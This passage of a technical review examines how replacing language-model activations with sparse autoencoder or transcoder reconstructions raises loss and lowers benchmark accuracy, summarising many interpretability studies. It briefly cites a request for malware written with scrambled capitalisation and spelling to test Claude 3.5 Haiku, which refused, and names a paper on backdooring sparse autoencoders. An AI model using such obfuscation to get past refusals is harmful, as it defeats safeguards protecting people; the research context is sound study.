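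The loss from an MLP splice is not always small either, as the splice in Gemma-7B's last block showed. The loss depends on how much the later computation relies on the term that the splice replaces.

He and colleagues found that SAEs at the attention output preserved performance worst in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which seems to contradict the Gemma results. They suggest that attention outputs are harder to replace because these depend more on relations between tokens. The Gemma SAEs are also placed earlier, reconstructing the attention heads' outputs before the layer combines and normalizes them, while the Qwen SAEs reconstruct the attention layer's final output. The normalization would correct a Gemma reconstruction whose only error was too small a norm.

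The scoring method may also matter. He et al. call their measure delta LM loss, but describe it as how much of its original performance the model recovers. If they scored recovery relative to an ablation, attention outputs could look worst even while adding the least loss, as they did in Gemma-7B. The raw losses would be needed to tell whether Qwen really reverses the order.

### Three splices of 0.1 nats each

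If splices at layers 5, 10 and 15 of a model each cause a KL divergence of 0.1 nats when made alone, making all three in the same run could cause a divergence much larger or much smaller than 0.3 nats.

Let δ₁ be the first SAE's error, y the original activation at the second splice, and A a matrix that approximates what the layers in between do to a small change. The second SAE receives y + Aδ₁ where it would normally receive y. If it makes an error e on this input, its output is

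y + Aδ₁ + e.

Even a perfect second SAE, with e = 0, would pass on the first error, because it copies whatever it receives.

If e is the same as it would have been on the original activation, the quadratic formula gives a combined cost of

c₁ + c₂ + 2ρ√(c₁c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two splices alone. The number ρ measures how well the errors' effects on the output line up. It is 1 if they push the output in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For three splices of 0.1 nats with the same ρ between every pair, the total is 0.3 + 0.6ρ:

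| ρ | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

The increases in loss from separate splices add up exactly only if the errors are unrelated. If three equal errors line up perfectly, they act as one error three times as long, which raises the loss nine times as much as a single splice does.

The altered input can also change e. Suppose none of the three SAEs has a direction for "this text is in French", and this omission accounts for all the damage. The first splice removes the information. Unless the layers in between recompute it, the other two SAEs have nothing left to remove, and the total stays near 0.1. But the altered input can also push an entry below its threshold, so that the second SAE drops a direction it would otherwise have kept. Ordinary SAEs train only on original activations, not on ones that an earlier splice has distorted.

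Plateaus give another reason to expect a loss of more than 0.3. Three perpendicular errors of length 1 combine into an error of length 1.73. If the later layers can damp errors up to length 1.5, each splice alone would do little harm, but the three together would push the activation off the plateau.

An early objection to Bloom's figures drew on these possibilities. A loss below 3.6 looked good by the standards of the time, but a single SAE raised the loss by 0.3 nats, roughly the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The errors of several SAEs might add up, perhaps faster than linearly. If the increases from all twelve SAEs simply added, the total would be 1.67 nats, for a loss of about 5. That total is uncertain by 0.6 nats because the original loss was rounded, and the comparison with Pythia is loose because the texts and tokenizers differ. Bloom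 had not run more than one SAE at once, but in occasional checks he had seen errors from an early splice carry forward into later activations.

Splicing in many SAEs also takes a lot of memory, which researchers can reduce by storing numbers at lower precision. Lieberum and colleagues found that switching both the SAE and the model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers had a negligible effect on the loss added by splicing.

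### Replacing every MLP layer

Much of the evidence on large stacks comes from transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed as sparse replacements for MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs at equal L0 in Gemma 2 2B and found that transcoders added more loss. This might be expected, because a transcoder has to predict the layer's output instead of copying it, but Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Possible reasons for the discrepancy include Gemma's different kind of MLP layer, training methods that help SAEs more than transcoders, and a mistake in either implementation.

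*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test a set of transcoders. The single-layer test replaces one MLP at a time. The clean-input test replaces every MLP, but each transcoder's encoder receives the activation from the original model. The error-propagating test also replaces every MLP, but the encoders receive activations altered by earlier replacements. Transcoders that reproduced every MLP's computation exactly would do about equally well on all three tests.

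Comparing the tests helps show where the extra loss comes from. If three transcoders each raise the loss by 0.1 nats alone, and together raise it by 0.35 nats on clean inputs and 0.5 nats on altered ones, then 0.05 nats would come from the way their errors combine and 0.15 nats from their response to altered inputs. A dictionary trained in one of these settings may do worse in another, for instance if it has learned to correct errors that are no longer there.

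Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a stack for an 18-layer Anthropic research model with 17 MLP layers. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a direction that becomes active at one layer can contribute to the output of that MLP and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l),

where f(k) lists the entries active at layer k and D(k→l) holds the directions through which they write to layer l. A property that the model detects early can therefore contribute to many later layers without each of them having to detect it again.

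The largest version had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When its reconstructions replaced every MLP output, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

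Small losses at each layer can explain a result this low. If each of the 17 replacements independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all of them together would preserve it 0.96¹⁷ = 50% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. The transcoder had trained only on the original model's activations, but in the stack it received altered ones. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, matched the original model less often. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the best cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features and 235 active per token, yet its reconstruction error was almost twice as high, at 21.7%.

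### Stacks in other models

In later experiments, replacing more layers also generally did more damage, but the amount varied widely. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) replaces layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with sparse adapters. The KL divergence was always lower when the adapters replaced only some layers than when they replaced all. If the errors had largely canceled, removing some of the adapters should have made the output worse at least sometimes.

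Errors can cancel, though. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the activations remained close to the original model's, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. The adapters seem to have relied more on one another to correct errors. A low divergence for a complete stack therefore doesn't show that each part performs its own layer's function.

The loss also depends on how many tokens are affected. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests stacks of transcoders in CLIP, an image model that divides a picture into patches and collects information for classification in a separate summary token. Replacing all 12 MLP layers at the summary token alone left accuracy essentially unchanged, at between 61.3% and 61.7% for one version of CLIP on a standard set of small images, depending on the kind of transcoder. Replacing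 them at every token clearly reduced accuracy, though replacing only the last two layers at every token hardly did. A likely reason is that intact patches keep supplying the summary token with correct information through the attention layers, which they can't do when the activations are replaced at every token. A full splice in a language model is more like replacing all the layers at every token.

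In an image generator, errors can affect details much more than the overall result. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 of the MLP layers it studies in FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, and leaves attention and normalization alone. The altered model generated pictures for 512 prompts in four steps, so errors also carried over from one step to the next. The sample pictures kept the original composition, object placement and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

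*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaces every MLP layer with transcoders in a version of Pythia-410M that predicts cell types from gene data. The loss rose somewhat, but stayed far below its level when the researchers removed all the MLPs. Removing the MLPs is a weak baseline, for the same reason that zero ablation of the residual stream is. The neuron-based replacements in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* are a stronger baseline, and every version had a substantially lower KL divergence than the transcoders.

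These results don't determine ρ for three splices that each add 0.1 nats of loss on their own. The measurements of token agreement, classification accuracy and image quality don't convert into nats, and most of these stacks replace only MLP outputs, leaving the rest of the residual stream in place. The total seems likely to exceed 0.1 nats, but it could be above or below 0.3.

### Adding the error back

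Someone who wants to trace how a model reaches an answer may need dictionaries at many layers, and the combined damage could change the answer itself. Marks, Rager and colleagues avoided this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by writing each activation as

x = x̂ + ε,

where ε = x − x̂ is the error term, the reconstruction error with its sign reversed. Their circuits are graphs of the components that most influence a prediction, and an error term can be one of these components alongside the dictionary directions. Because the error terms restore the original output, the loss no longer says anything about the quality of the dictionaries, however many the model contains.

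Ameisen and colleagues do something similar with their cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model, which runs on the reconstructions alone, from the local one, which adds the error back to each reconstruction. The 50% agreement is for the full model. The local model is specific to one prompt and also freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run, so that one feature's direct influence on another is linear. Its output on that prompt is exactly the original model's.

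In the resulting graph, each error is a node with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that it affected the answer but not what produced it. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on these nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

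In one example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the influence avoids errors at each step, then 0.8^2.3 ≈ 60% avoids them over a path of 2.3 steps. With 78% and 3.7 steps, about 40% does. These path lengths are the averages for the two kinds of transcoder on another prompt, so the close match to the replacement scores may be partly luck, but the calculation illustrates why shorter paths help.

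Researchers prune these graphs to a readable size before studying them, which leaves out even more. For one prompt, the default setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Errors sometimes hide the most important part of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitalization and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful. A transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its training data, but people might most want an explanation for such unusual text. The experiment with singular and plural verbs suggests that errors can also contain relevant information on ordinary sentences.

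Error terms can also make the local model less accurate when a researcher intervenes on it. If removing a feature would change the transcoder's error at the next layer, the local model still uses the error from the original run. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch by making the same changes in the local model and the real one. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries were worse at predicting the size of the effects. The frozen errors may not be the main cause of these differences, since the researchers suspect the frozen normalization factors. Whatever the cause, two models that agree perfectly on a prompt can respond very differently to the same intervention.

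A graph with few errors can still describe the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose workings are known. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behavior but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which common sparsity penalties encouraged. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in their own model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so its graph did not show this interaction.

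## Which tokens, positions and texts lose most

If splicing in the SAE's reconstructions raises the average loss by 0.1 nats, every prediction may have become slightly worse, with the probability of each true token falling by about 10%. Or the loss may have risen by 5 nats on one prediction in fifty, leaving that true token with 1/148 of its original probability, and stayed the same on the rest. Someone using the SAE to study a particular sentence needs to know which case applies.

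### Describing the whole distribution

These three invented splices have the same average cost:

| | Small losses everywhere | Rare large losses | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss (nats) | +0.1 on every token | +5 on 2% of tokens, 0 on the rest | +0.3 on 60% of tokens, −0.2 on 40% |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Tokens that improve | 0% | 0% | 40% |
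| Share of all losses from the worst 2% of tokens | 2% | 100% | 3% |

The median and a high percentile are enough to tell the first two apart. To identify the third, a researcher also has to record whether each token got worse or better, because the losses come to 0.18 nats per token and the gains to 0.08, and the mean shows only the difference of 0.10.

Rare large losses also make the mean less reliable. In the second column, the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, so even with 1,000 independent tokens the standard error of the mean is 0.02 nats, a fifth of the mean. Tokens from the same text are not independent, which makes the standard error larger.

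Reconstructions often improve individual predictions. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations*, spliced Bloom's SAEs into GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages whose last word the model has to predict. The probability of the correct word rose on some passages and fell on others, and the same passage could gain at one layer and lose at another. For each dictionary direction, they also averaged this change over the passages where the direction was active. Some directions at every layer had a positive average, but far fewer had more improved passages than worsened ones, because a few very large gains had pulled the averages up.

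When a splice covers the whole text, the prediction at position 50 may be wrong because of a bad reconstruction at position 12, so a list of losses by position doesn't show which reconstructions caused them. Splicing a single position, as Gurnee did at position 32, isolates the effect of that reconstruction, but covering every position in a text of 1,024 tokens would take 1,024 runs.

### Context matters more than the token

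Gurnee found that the gap between the damage from reconstructions and the damage from random points varied with position in the text. The gap was larger where the reconstruction had a lower cosine similarity to the original, and it was slightly related to the number of active directions. The strongest correlations he found were with the gap at other layers.

Those correlations suggest that some tokens are consistently hard for SAEs. But neighboring layers share much of the residual stream, so their SAEs receive similar activations. Some predictions may also be sensitive to any disturbance, which would widen the gap at every layer if the extra damage grows with the random damage.

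Gurnee then listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6, among those that occurred at least five times. They looked rare, yet across all tokens he found no correlation between frequency and the gap. He attributed the rare tokens' place on the list to sampling. If the gap for a single occurrence has a standard deviation of 1, the average gap has a standard deviation of 0.45 over 5 occurrences and 0.014 over 5,000. Rare tokens will therefore fill both the top and the bottom of such a ranking even if frequency has no effect on the gap. The gap also varied a lot between occurrences of the same token, so Gurnee thought the failures depend mostly on context.

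Token frequency does matter for the first token after the start-of-text marker, where *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that Bloom's SAEs had lower squared error on more common tokens. The activation there depends on that token alone, so the SAE is trained on the same vector every time a text starts with it. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are at most about 50,000 possible activations at this position and 2.5 billion at the next. Further into a text, almost every activation is one that did not occur in the SAE's training data, however common the token. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding, particularly as that one concerns KL divergence rather than squared error.

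### Larger dictionaries struggle in the same places

Engels and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE does well on the tokens that a smaller one reconstructs badly. They took SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active directions, and predicted the larger SAE's squared error at each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a single constant. If the constant is 0.8, for instance, errors of 40 and 10 should become 32 and 8. The predictions were good, although they got worse as the difference in size grew. Larger SAEs thus mostly reduce the error by a similar proportion at every token, and the tokens that a smaller SAE reconstructs badly remain the harder ones for a larger SAE.

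They could also predict the squared error well with a linear function of the activation, which explained 70% to 95% of the error's variance for most of the SAEs they tested. In Gemma 2 9B, the token's identity, the number of active directions, the activation's length and the model's own loss each predicted the error much less well, except that in the first few layers the token's identity predicted it better than the activation did. These results agree with Gurnee's view that context matters most. The model's own loss predicted the error poorly, so SAEs don't simply fail wherever the text is hard to predict.

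All these results concern the length of the error, not the loss it causes. No one seems to have published the equivalent test for splicing, which would check whether a small SAE's KL divergence at each token predicts a larger SAE's.

### The first position and other outliers

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports how common outliers, or tokens with massive activations, are in several models. Outliers made up less than 0.2% of tokens in most of the models and no more than 0.22% in any. In Gemma 1 2B, every outlier was a start-of-text marker. In Mistral-7B, 63% of outliers were start-of-text markers, 26% were the first line break in a text and 11% were paragraph symbols. Leaving out the first position therefore doesn't always remove all the outliers.

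These few tokens can account for a good part of the loss. Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on Mistral-7B and spliced it into the chat version of the same model:

| Outliers | Mean squared error | Variance explained | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1,327 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Included | 724,350 | 32.2% | 0.14 |

Outliers, about 0.2% of tokens, added 0.04 nats, over a quarter of the total increase in loss. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to errors that cascade to other positions. An SAE trained on the chat model itself added 0.08 nats with or without the outliers. Splicing outliers therefore does not always add much loss, but it does when the SAE has not learned to reconstruct them.

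An evaluation can leave out the first position in two ways. It can keep the original activation there, so later tokens still have an intact attention sink. Or it can splice in the reconstruction and omit only that position's loss from the average, so the damage to later predictions still counts. Lieberum and colleagues describe masking special tokens when they aggregate results, which sounds like the second method, and McDougall and colleagues use the same wording. The choice can greatly affect the measured loss for SAEs that never trained on massive activations, like the one Delisle and Tan spliced into GPT-2.

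SAEs reconstruct the ordinary tokens just after the first position unusually well. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that squared error was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose rapidly. It leveled off after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs and more gradually for residual-stream SAEs. For MLP SAEs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention uses long context more, while MLP layers do more local work, such as recognizing short phrases.

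Splicing in SAE reconstructions also seemed to increase loss slightly less on the first few tokens of a sequence, especially in the residual stream, but the measurements were too noisy for a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, SAEs look somewhat better when evaluated on short sequences than on long ones.

### SAEs trained on short texts

Bloom trained and evaluated his GPT-2 SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens. He reported spliced losses of 3.33 nats at layer 1, where the splice barely raised the loss, and 3.45 at layer 7. When Sam Marks tested the SAEs on web text of any length, he got 6.45 and 4.38. He reproduced Bloom's figures after cutting the texts to 128 tokens.

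For each position in sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, Anders and Bloom measured squared error, the number of active directions and the loss added by splicing in the reconstructions. All three stayed normal up to position 128 and then rose sharply. The rise was largest in the early layers, and in the last layers it didn't start until about position 200. Gurnee's sequences were 128 tokens long, so this failure doesn't affect his results.

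*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024) explains an SAE's errors at the input to the first block. The activation there is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, a separate learned vector for each position. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 directions represent position. Most of them cover a range of neighboring positions, but the first few positions have their own. The SAE was trained only on positions up to 128, so it has no directions for later ones. At those later positions, it activates directions for much earlier positions, and the unfamiliar position embeddings also interfere with directions for tokens. For example, a direction for arrows such as "->" becomes active on the token "leep".

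Position embeddings may not explain the failure at later layers. Anders pointed out that activations after the first block have about ten times the norm of those before it, so the position embedding is a small part of what the later SAEs reconstruct. He suspected that unfamiliar activations make it harder for the encoder to tell real features from noise.

Most newer models don't add position embeddings to the residual stream. They use rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention layers, and SAEs for one such model, Pythia, don't seem to break down in this way. The collapse may be peculiar to GPT-2 and models like it. But this doesn't show that SAEs work well on very long texts. Gao and colleagues used only 64 tokens of context throughout, including for the GPT-4 result, and the Gemma Scope evaluations stop at 1,024. Current models can process far longer documents, but there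 seem to be no measurements of how much loss the reconstructions add deep into them.

### Web text, chat and other languages

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much splicing in SAE reconstructions raised the loss on different parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The increase was smallest on generated mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic, and largest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The researchers attribute the Europarl result to SAE training data that was mostly English. Increases per token are hard to compare across languages, though, because tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others. Comparisons that correct for this are hard to find, as are tests on code that compare splicing in an SAE trained mainly on code with splicing in a general one.

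For chat, there is a more direct comparison. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by the group behind the Mistral experiments, trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both reconstruct the middle of the residual stream in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, and the researchers tested each on both kinds of text:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Splice cost (nats) |
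|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |

Both SAEs used more directions on unfamiliar text and still added more loss. The Pile SAE added 0.222 nats more loss on chat than on the Pile, but about half of that increase is not due to the mismatch in training data, since even the chat SAE added 0.390 nats on chat. The chat SAE transferred much worse, adding more than twice as much loss on the Pile as the Pile SAE did.

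In the base version of the same model, the loss increase was smaller on chat text. An SAE trained and tested on chat added 0.159 nats, while one trained and tested on the Pile added 0.274. These figures come from only 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens and one SAE per combination, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

The change in loss can differ sharply between a user's instructions and a model's answers, which an average over the whole conversation doesn't show. Kissane and colleagues generated answers to about 50 instructions with Mistral's chat model, then spliced in an SAE trained on that model, either only at the answer tokens or only at the instruction tokens. On the answers, the loss rose from 0.16 nats to 0.46, so the geometric mean probability of the true token fell from 85% to 63%. On the instructions, the loss fell from 3.25 to 3.17. If the two sides had equal numbers of tokens,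 the average increase would be 0.11 nats, well below the 0.30 on the answers. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what the user will type, so the improvement on the instructions is hard to interpret.

The text used to train an SAE may matter more than whether its training activations came from the base or the chat model. On those answers, the SAE trained on base Mistral added 0.33 nats, only 0.03 more than the one trained on the chat model. Lieberum and colleagues found a similarly small difference for Gemma 2 9B, although the base SAEs explained noticeably less variance. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses existing features, and that the new features it adds matter little for predicting the next token. But transfer failed for Gemma 1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

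For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their base SAEs on conversations, using prompts from two public collections and answers from the Gemma models. Their report doesn't compare how much splicing in the SAEs raises the loss on chat before and after fine-tuning, or break the increase down by position, language or type of text.

General SAEs also appear to lack directions needed to reconstruct specialized text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE on an existing SAE's reconstruction error in a given domain. Adding the second SAE's output to the first's improved reconstruction and lowered the spliced loss in all three domains tested, and changed the results on general text by less than 1%.

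Text can also be unusual in form rather than subject. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on simple stories without spelling mistakes. They used one character per token so that a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more distinct directions became active over a story. Adding typos to exam questions also raised the number in Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAEs could respond to strange input by activating more directions, whereas a TopK SAE activates a fixed number per token and would probably make larger errors. They did not splice in the reconstructions, so how much loss a typo adds is unknown.

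## What capabilities survive when the model runs on reconstructions

A splice that barely raises the average loss can still remove a skill, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on any one skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on arithmetic, and losing the ability to add raises the loss on each of those tokens by 4 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.004 nats, about a twentieth of the 0.081 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for a splice in GPT-2. An increase that small would be easy to miss among the differences between SAEs.

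Lost capabilities are even harder to see in loss recovered. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B recovered 98.3% of the loss on average across layers, and says this confirms that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behavior. If ablation adds 10 nats, the missing 1.7% is 0.17 nats, enough to account for losing about 40 skills as rare as arithmetic in the example.

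A fall in loss does not show that every skill survived. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes SAEs whose reconstructions lowered cross-entropy by 0.20 nats with 64 active directions, while ordinary TopK SAEs raised it by 0.10. The lower loss means the model's predictions on that text improved on average, but they could still be worse on a particular task.

Researchers can test for a skill directly by running a benchmark on the spliced model and counting the right answers.

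### Accuracy above chance

Guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test, so a fair measure of what survives has to subtract it:

retention = (spliced accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If running on reconstructions lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 50% on a test where guessing scores 25%, the model keeps 25/35, or 71%, of its accuracy above chance. Dividing 50 by 60 would give 83%, but by that measure a model that only guesses would still keep 42% of its accuracy. When the model has to write the answer itself, chance is close to zero and the two measures nearly agree.

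Correcting for chance magnifies noise when the original model is close to guessing. On a test where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 28% to 27% counts as losing a third of the skill, though a few lucky answers could account for it. Retention also doesn't show which questions the model gets right. A model that loses correct answers on 15% of the test's questions and gains them on another 5% gets the same score as one that loses 10% and gains none. For an interpretability researcher, the share of questions on which both models choose the same answer is therefore also worth reporting.

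Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends only on which choice the model ranks highest. The probability of the right choice can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without affecting the score if the other three have 0.2 each. A tiny change can also affect the score if two choices were almost tied.

### Early tests on GPT-2 small

In 2024, Anders and Bloom proposed using established benchmarks to find out which tasks SAEs damage. They tested GPT-2 small on predicting the missing last word of 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark drawn from novels. Without an SAE, the model got 26.6% right. Replacing its activations with reconstructions from one of Bloom's residual-stream SAEs did little harm to this score at an early layer but lowered it appreciably at a late layer.

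Splices at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss on the passages, but accuracy was worse at layer 11. Anders and Bloom also sorted the passages into four groups by whether the original model and the spliced model each answered correctly. The SAE's squared error and the change in loss had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, so neither could be used to identify which answers the splice had changed.

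On a few passages, the spliced model gave the right word where the original model had preferred a wrong one, even though the splice made the right word less likely. This happened because the splice lowered the wrong word's probability even more. Such cases count as successes in an accuracy score, but the improvement is accidental.

### Lower KL divergence and worse accuracy

Deshpande's July 2026 experiment separates average fidelity from a particular skill more cleanly, because the SAEs it compares differ only in their training loss. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small, each SAE with 16,384 directions and about 32 active per token. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. One was trained with the standard loss, and the other with an extra term that protects linear readouts.

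Deshpande spliced all six into the unchanged model and tested them on 2,048 sequences of web text and 2,048 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The original model was right on 99.66% of the IOI prompts.

| Pair | KL on web text, as a multiple of the standard SAE's | Difference in IOI accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
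|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | −2.39 (−3.22 to −1.61) |
| 2 | 0.974 | −0.88 (−1.56 to −0.20) |
| 3 | 0.978 | −1.51 (−2.20 to −0.88) |

In every pair, the readout-protecting SAE had slightly lower squared error and preserved the model's predictions on web text slightly better. But it got 18 to 49 fewer of the 2,048 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts right, and it distorted the gap between the two names' scores more. A researcher choosing by squared error, KL divergence or average readout distortion would have picked the SAE that was worse at IOI every time.

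The model made about half a million predictions on the web text, and few of them can have required choosing between two names. Small gains on the rest easily outweigh a loss on those few.

The extra term is also meant to improve readouts on average, and it did not improve all of them. Among randomly chosen readouts, 67% to 69% were clearly better with the new SAEs and 9% to 10% were clearly better with the standard ones. GPT-2 may use readouts that got worse to identify the indirect object, or the information may have survived in a form that the later layers, whose weights did not change, could not use as well. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

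The experiment shows that average KL divergence can improve while performance drops measurably on a task the original model performs almost perfectly. It covers only one narrow task at one layer of a small model, so it does not establish that protecting readouts generally damages skills.

### Knowledge tests on larger models

Two papers give before-and-after scores for models with billions of parameters. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* tests Gemma 2 models of three sizes, each with one SAE spliced in. In the 2B model, the SAE is in the residual stream at layer 12. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tests Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a TopK SAE in the residual stream after layer 6. That SAE has 24,576 directions, 32 of them active per token.

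MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Both have four choices per question. The last column shows the result of the formula for retention above chance.

| Model | Test | Original | Spliced | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 49.3% | 44.2% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | 55.0% | 50.9% | 86% |
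| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 70.0% | 64.2% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | HellaSwag | 61.2% | 58.3% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 72.1% | 70.9% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | HellaSwag | 65.3% | 61.0% | 89% |
| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | 68.8% | 66.5% | 95% |

Most of the measured knowledge survives a single splice, but the losses for Gemma are well beyond sampling error, as each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 points. How much survives also depends on the test. The two smaller Gemma models lost more on MMLU than on HellaSwag, while the largest lost more on HellaSwag. Comparisons between sizes are rough because each model has its own SAE, but within the 27B model, the same splice removed 3% of MMLU performance and 11% of HellaSwag performance.

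The Gemma models were also tested on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. On its single-answer version, the splice lowered their scores by 1.0 to 3.6 points, with standard errors of about 1.6 points on each score. The 2B model scored only 24.1% before the splice, so it had little skill to lose. Phi-3 Mini, on a multiple-choice version, went from 65.0% to 66.3%. The TruthfulQA results in both papers are therefore weak evidence of how much capability survives.

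All these scores come from models with one SAE. Models with several at once would probably score much worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models* reports a loss on ordinary text of 3.55 nats with three SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1-8B and 7.83 nats with seven. The latter is a geometric mean probability of 0.04% for the true token, and a model with a loss that high would probably do little better than guessing on an exam.

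### Answers the model has to write out

A wrong prediction on a multiple-choice test affects only one question, but when a model writes a long answer, each token becomes part of its input, so one wrong token can cause more errors later. Ordinary measurements of the loss increase from splicing in reconstructions don't capture this effect, because the model receives the true preceding text at every position, regardless of what it predicted earlier.

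Small error rates compound over long outputs. Suppose a program is 200 tokens long, and at each token, replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions has a 0.6% chance of causing a mistake that breaks the program. If the mistakes are independent, about 30% (0.994²⁰⁰) of the programs that worked with the original activations will still work.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. The unaltered model passed 67.6% of the tasks. With an ordinary SAE spliced into one layer, the median pass rate across layers was 20.1%, about 30% of the original rate. Ordinary SAEs also noticeably changed the results at the middle layers of Gemma 3.

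Phi-3 Mini's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the model solves by writing out its working, rose from 82.5% to 85.7% with the SAE in place. O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back in their steering experiments. Doing that here would have left the score unchanged, so the 85.7% seems to be for the reconstruction alone. If the test used the standard 1,319 problems and the two runs were independent, the rise is a little over twice its standard error. That is weak evidence that an SAE can improve arithmetic, but stronger evidence that inserting one did no great harm here.

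Several differences could explain why one model kept its skill and the other did not. O'Brien and colleagues picked layer 6 because its SAE had a far lower training loss than those at the other layers they tried, whereas the Llama figure is a median over good and bad layers. They also put all the SAE's training text into Phi-3 Mini's chat format, which they used in the test too. The tasks also differ in how much error they tolerate, since one wrong variable name usually breaks a program, while a worked solution can still be correct with an oddly chosen word. Without the same SAE on both tests, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

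### Following instructions and refusing

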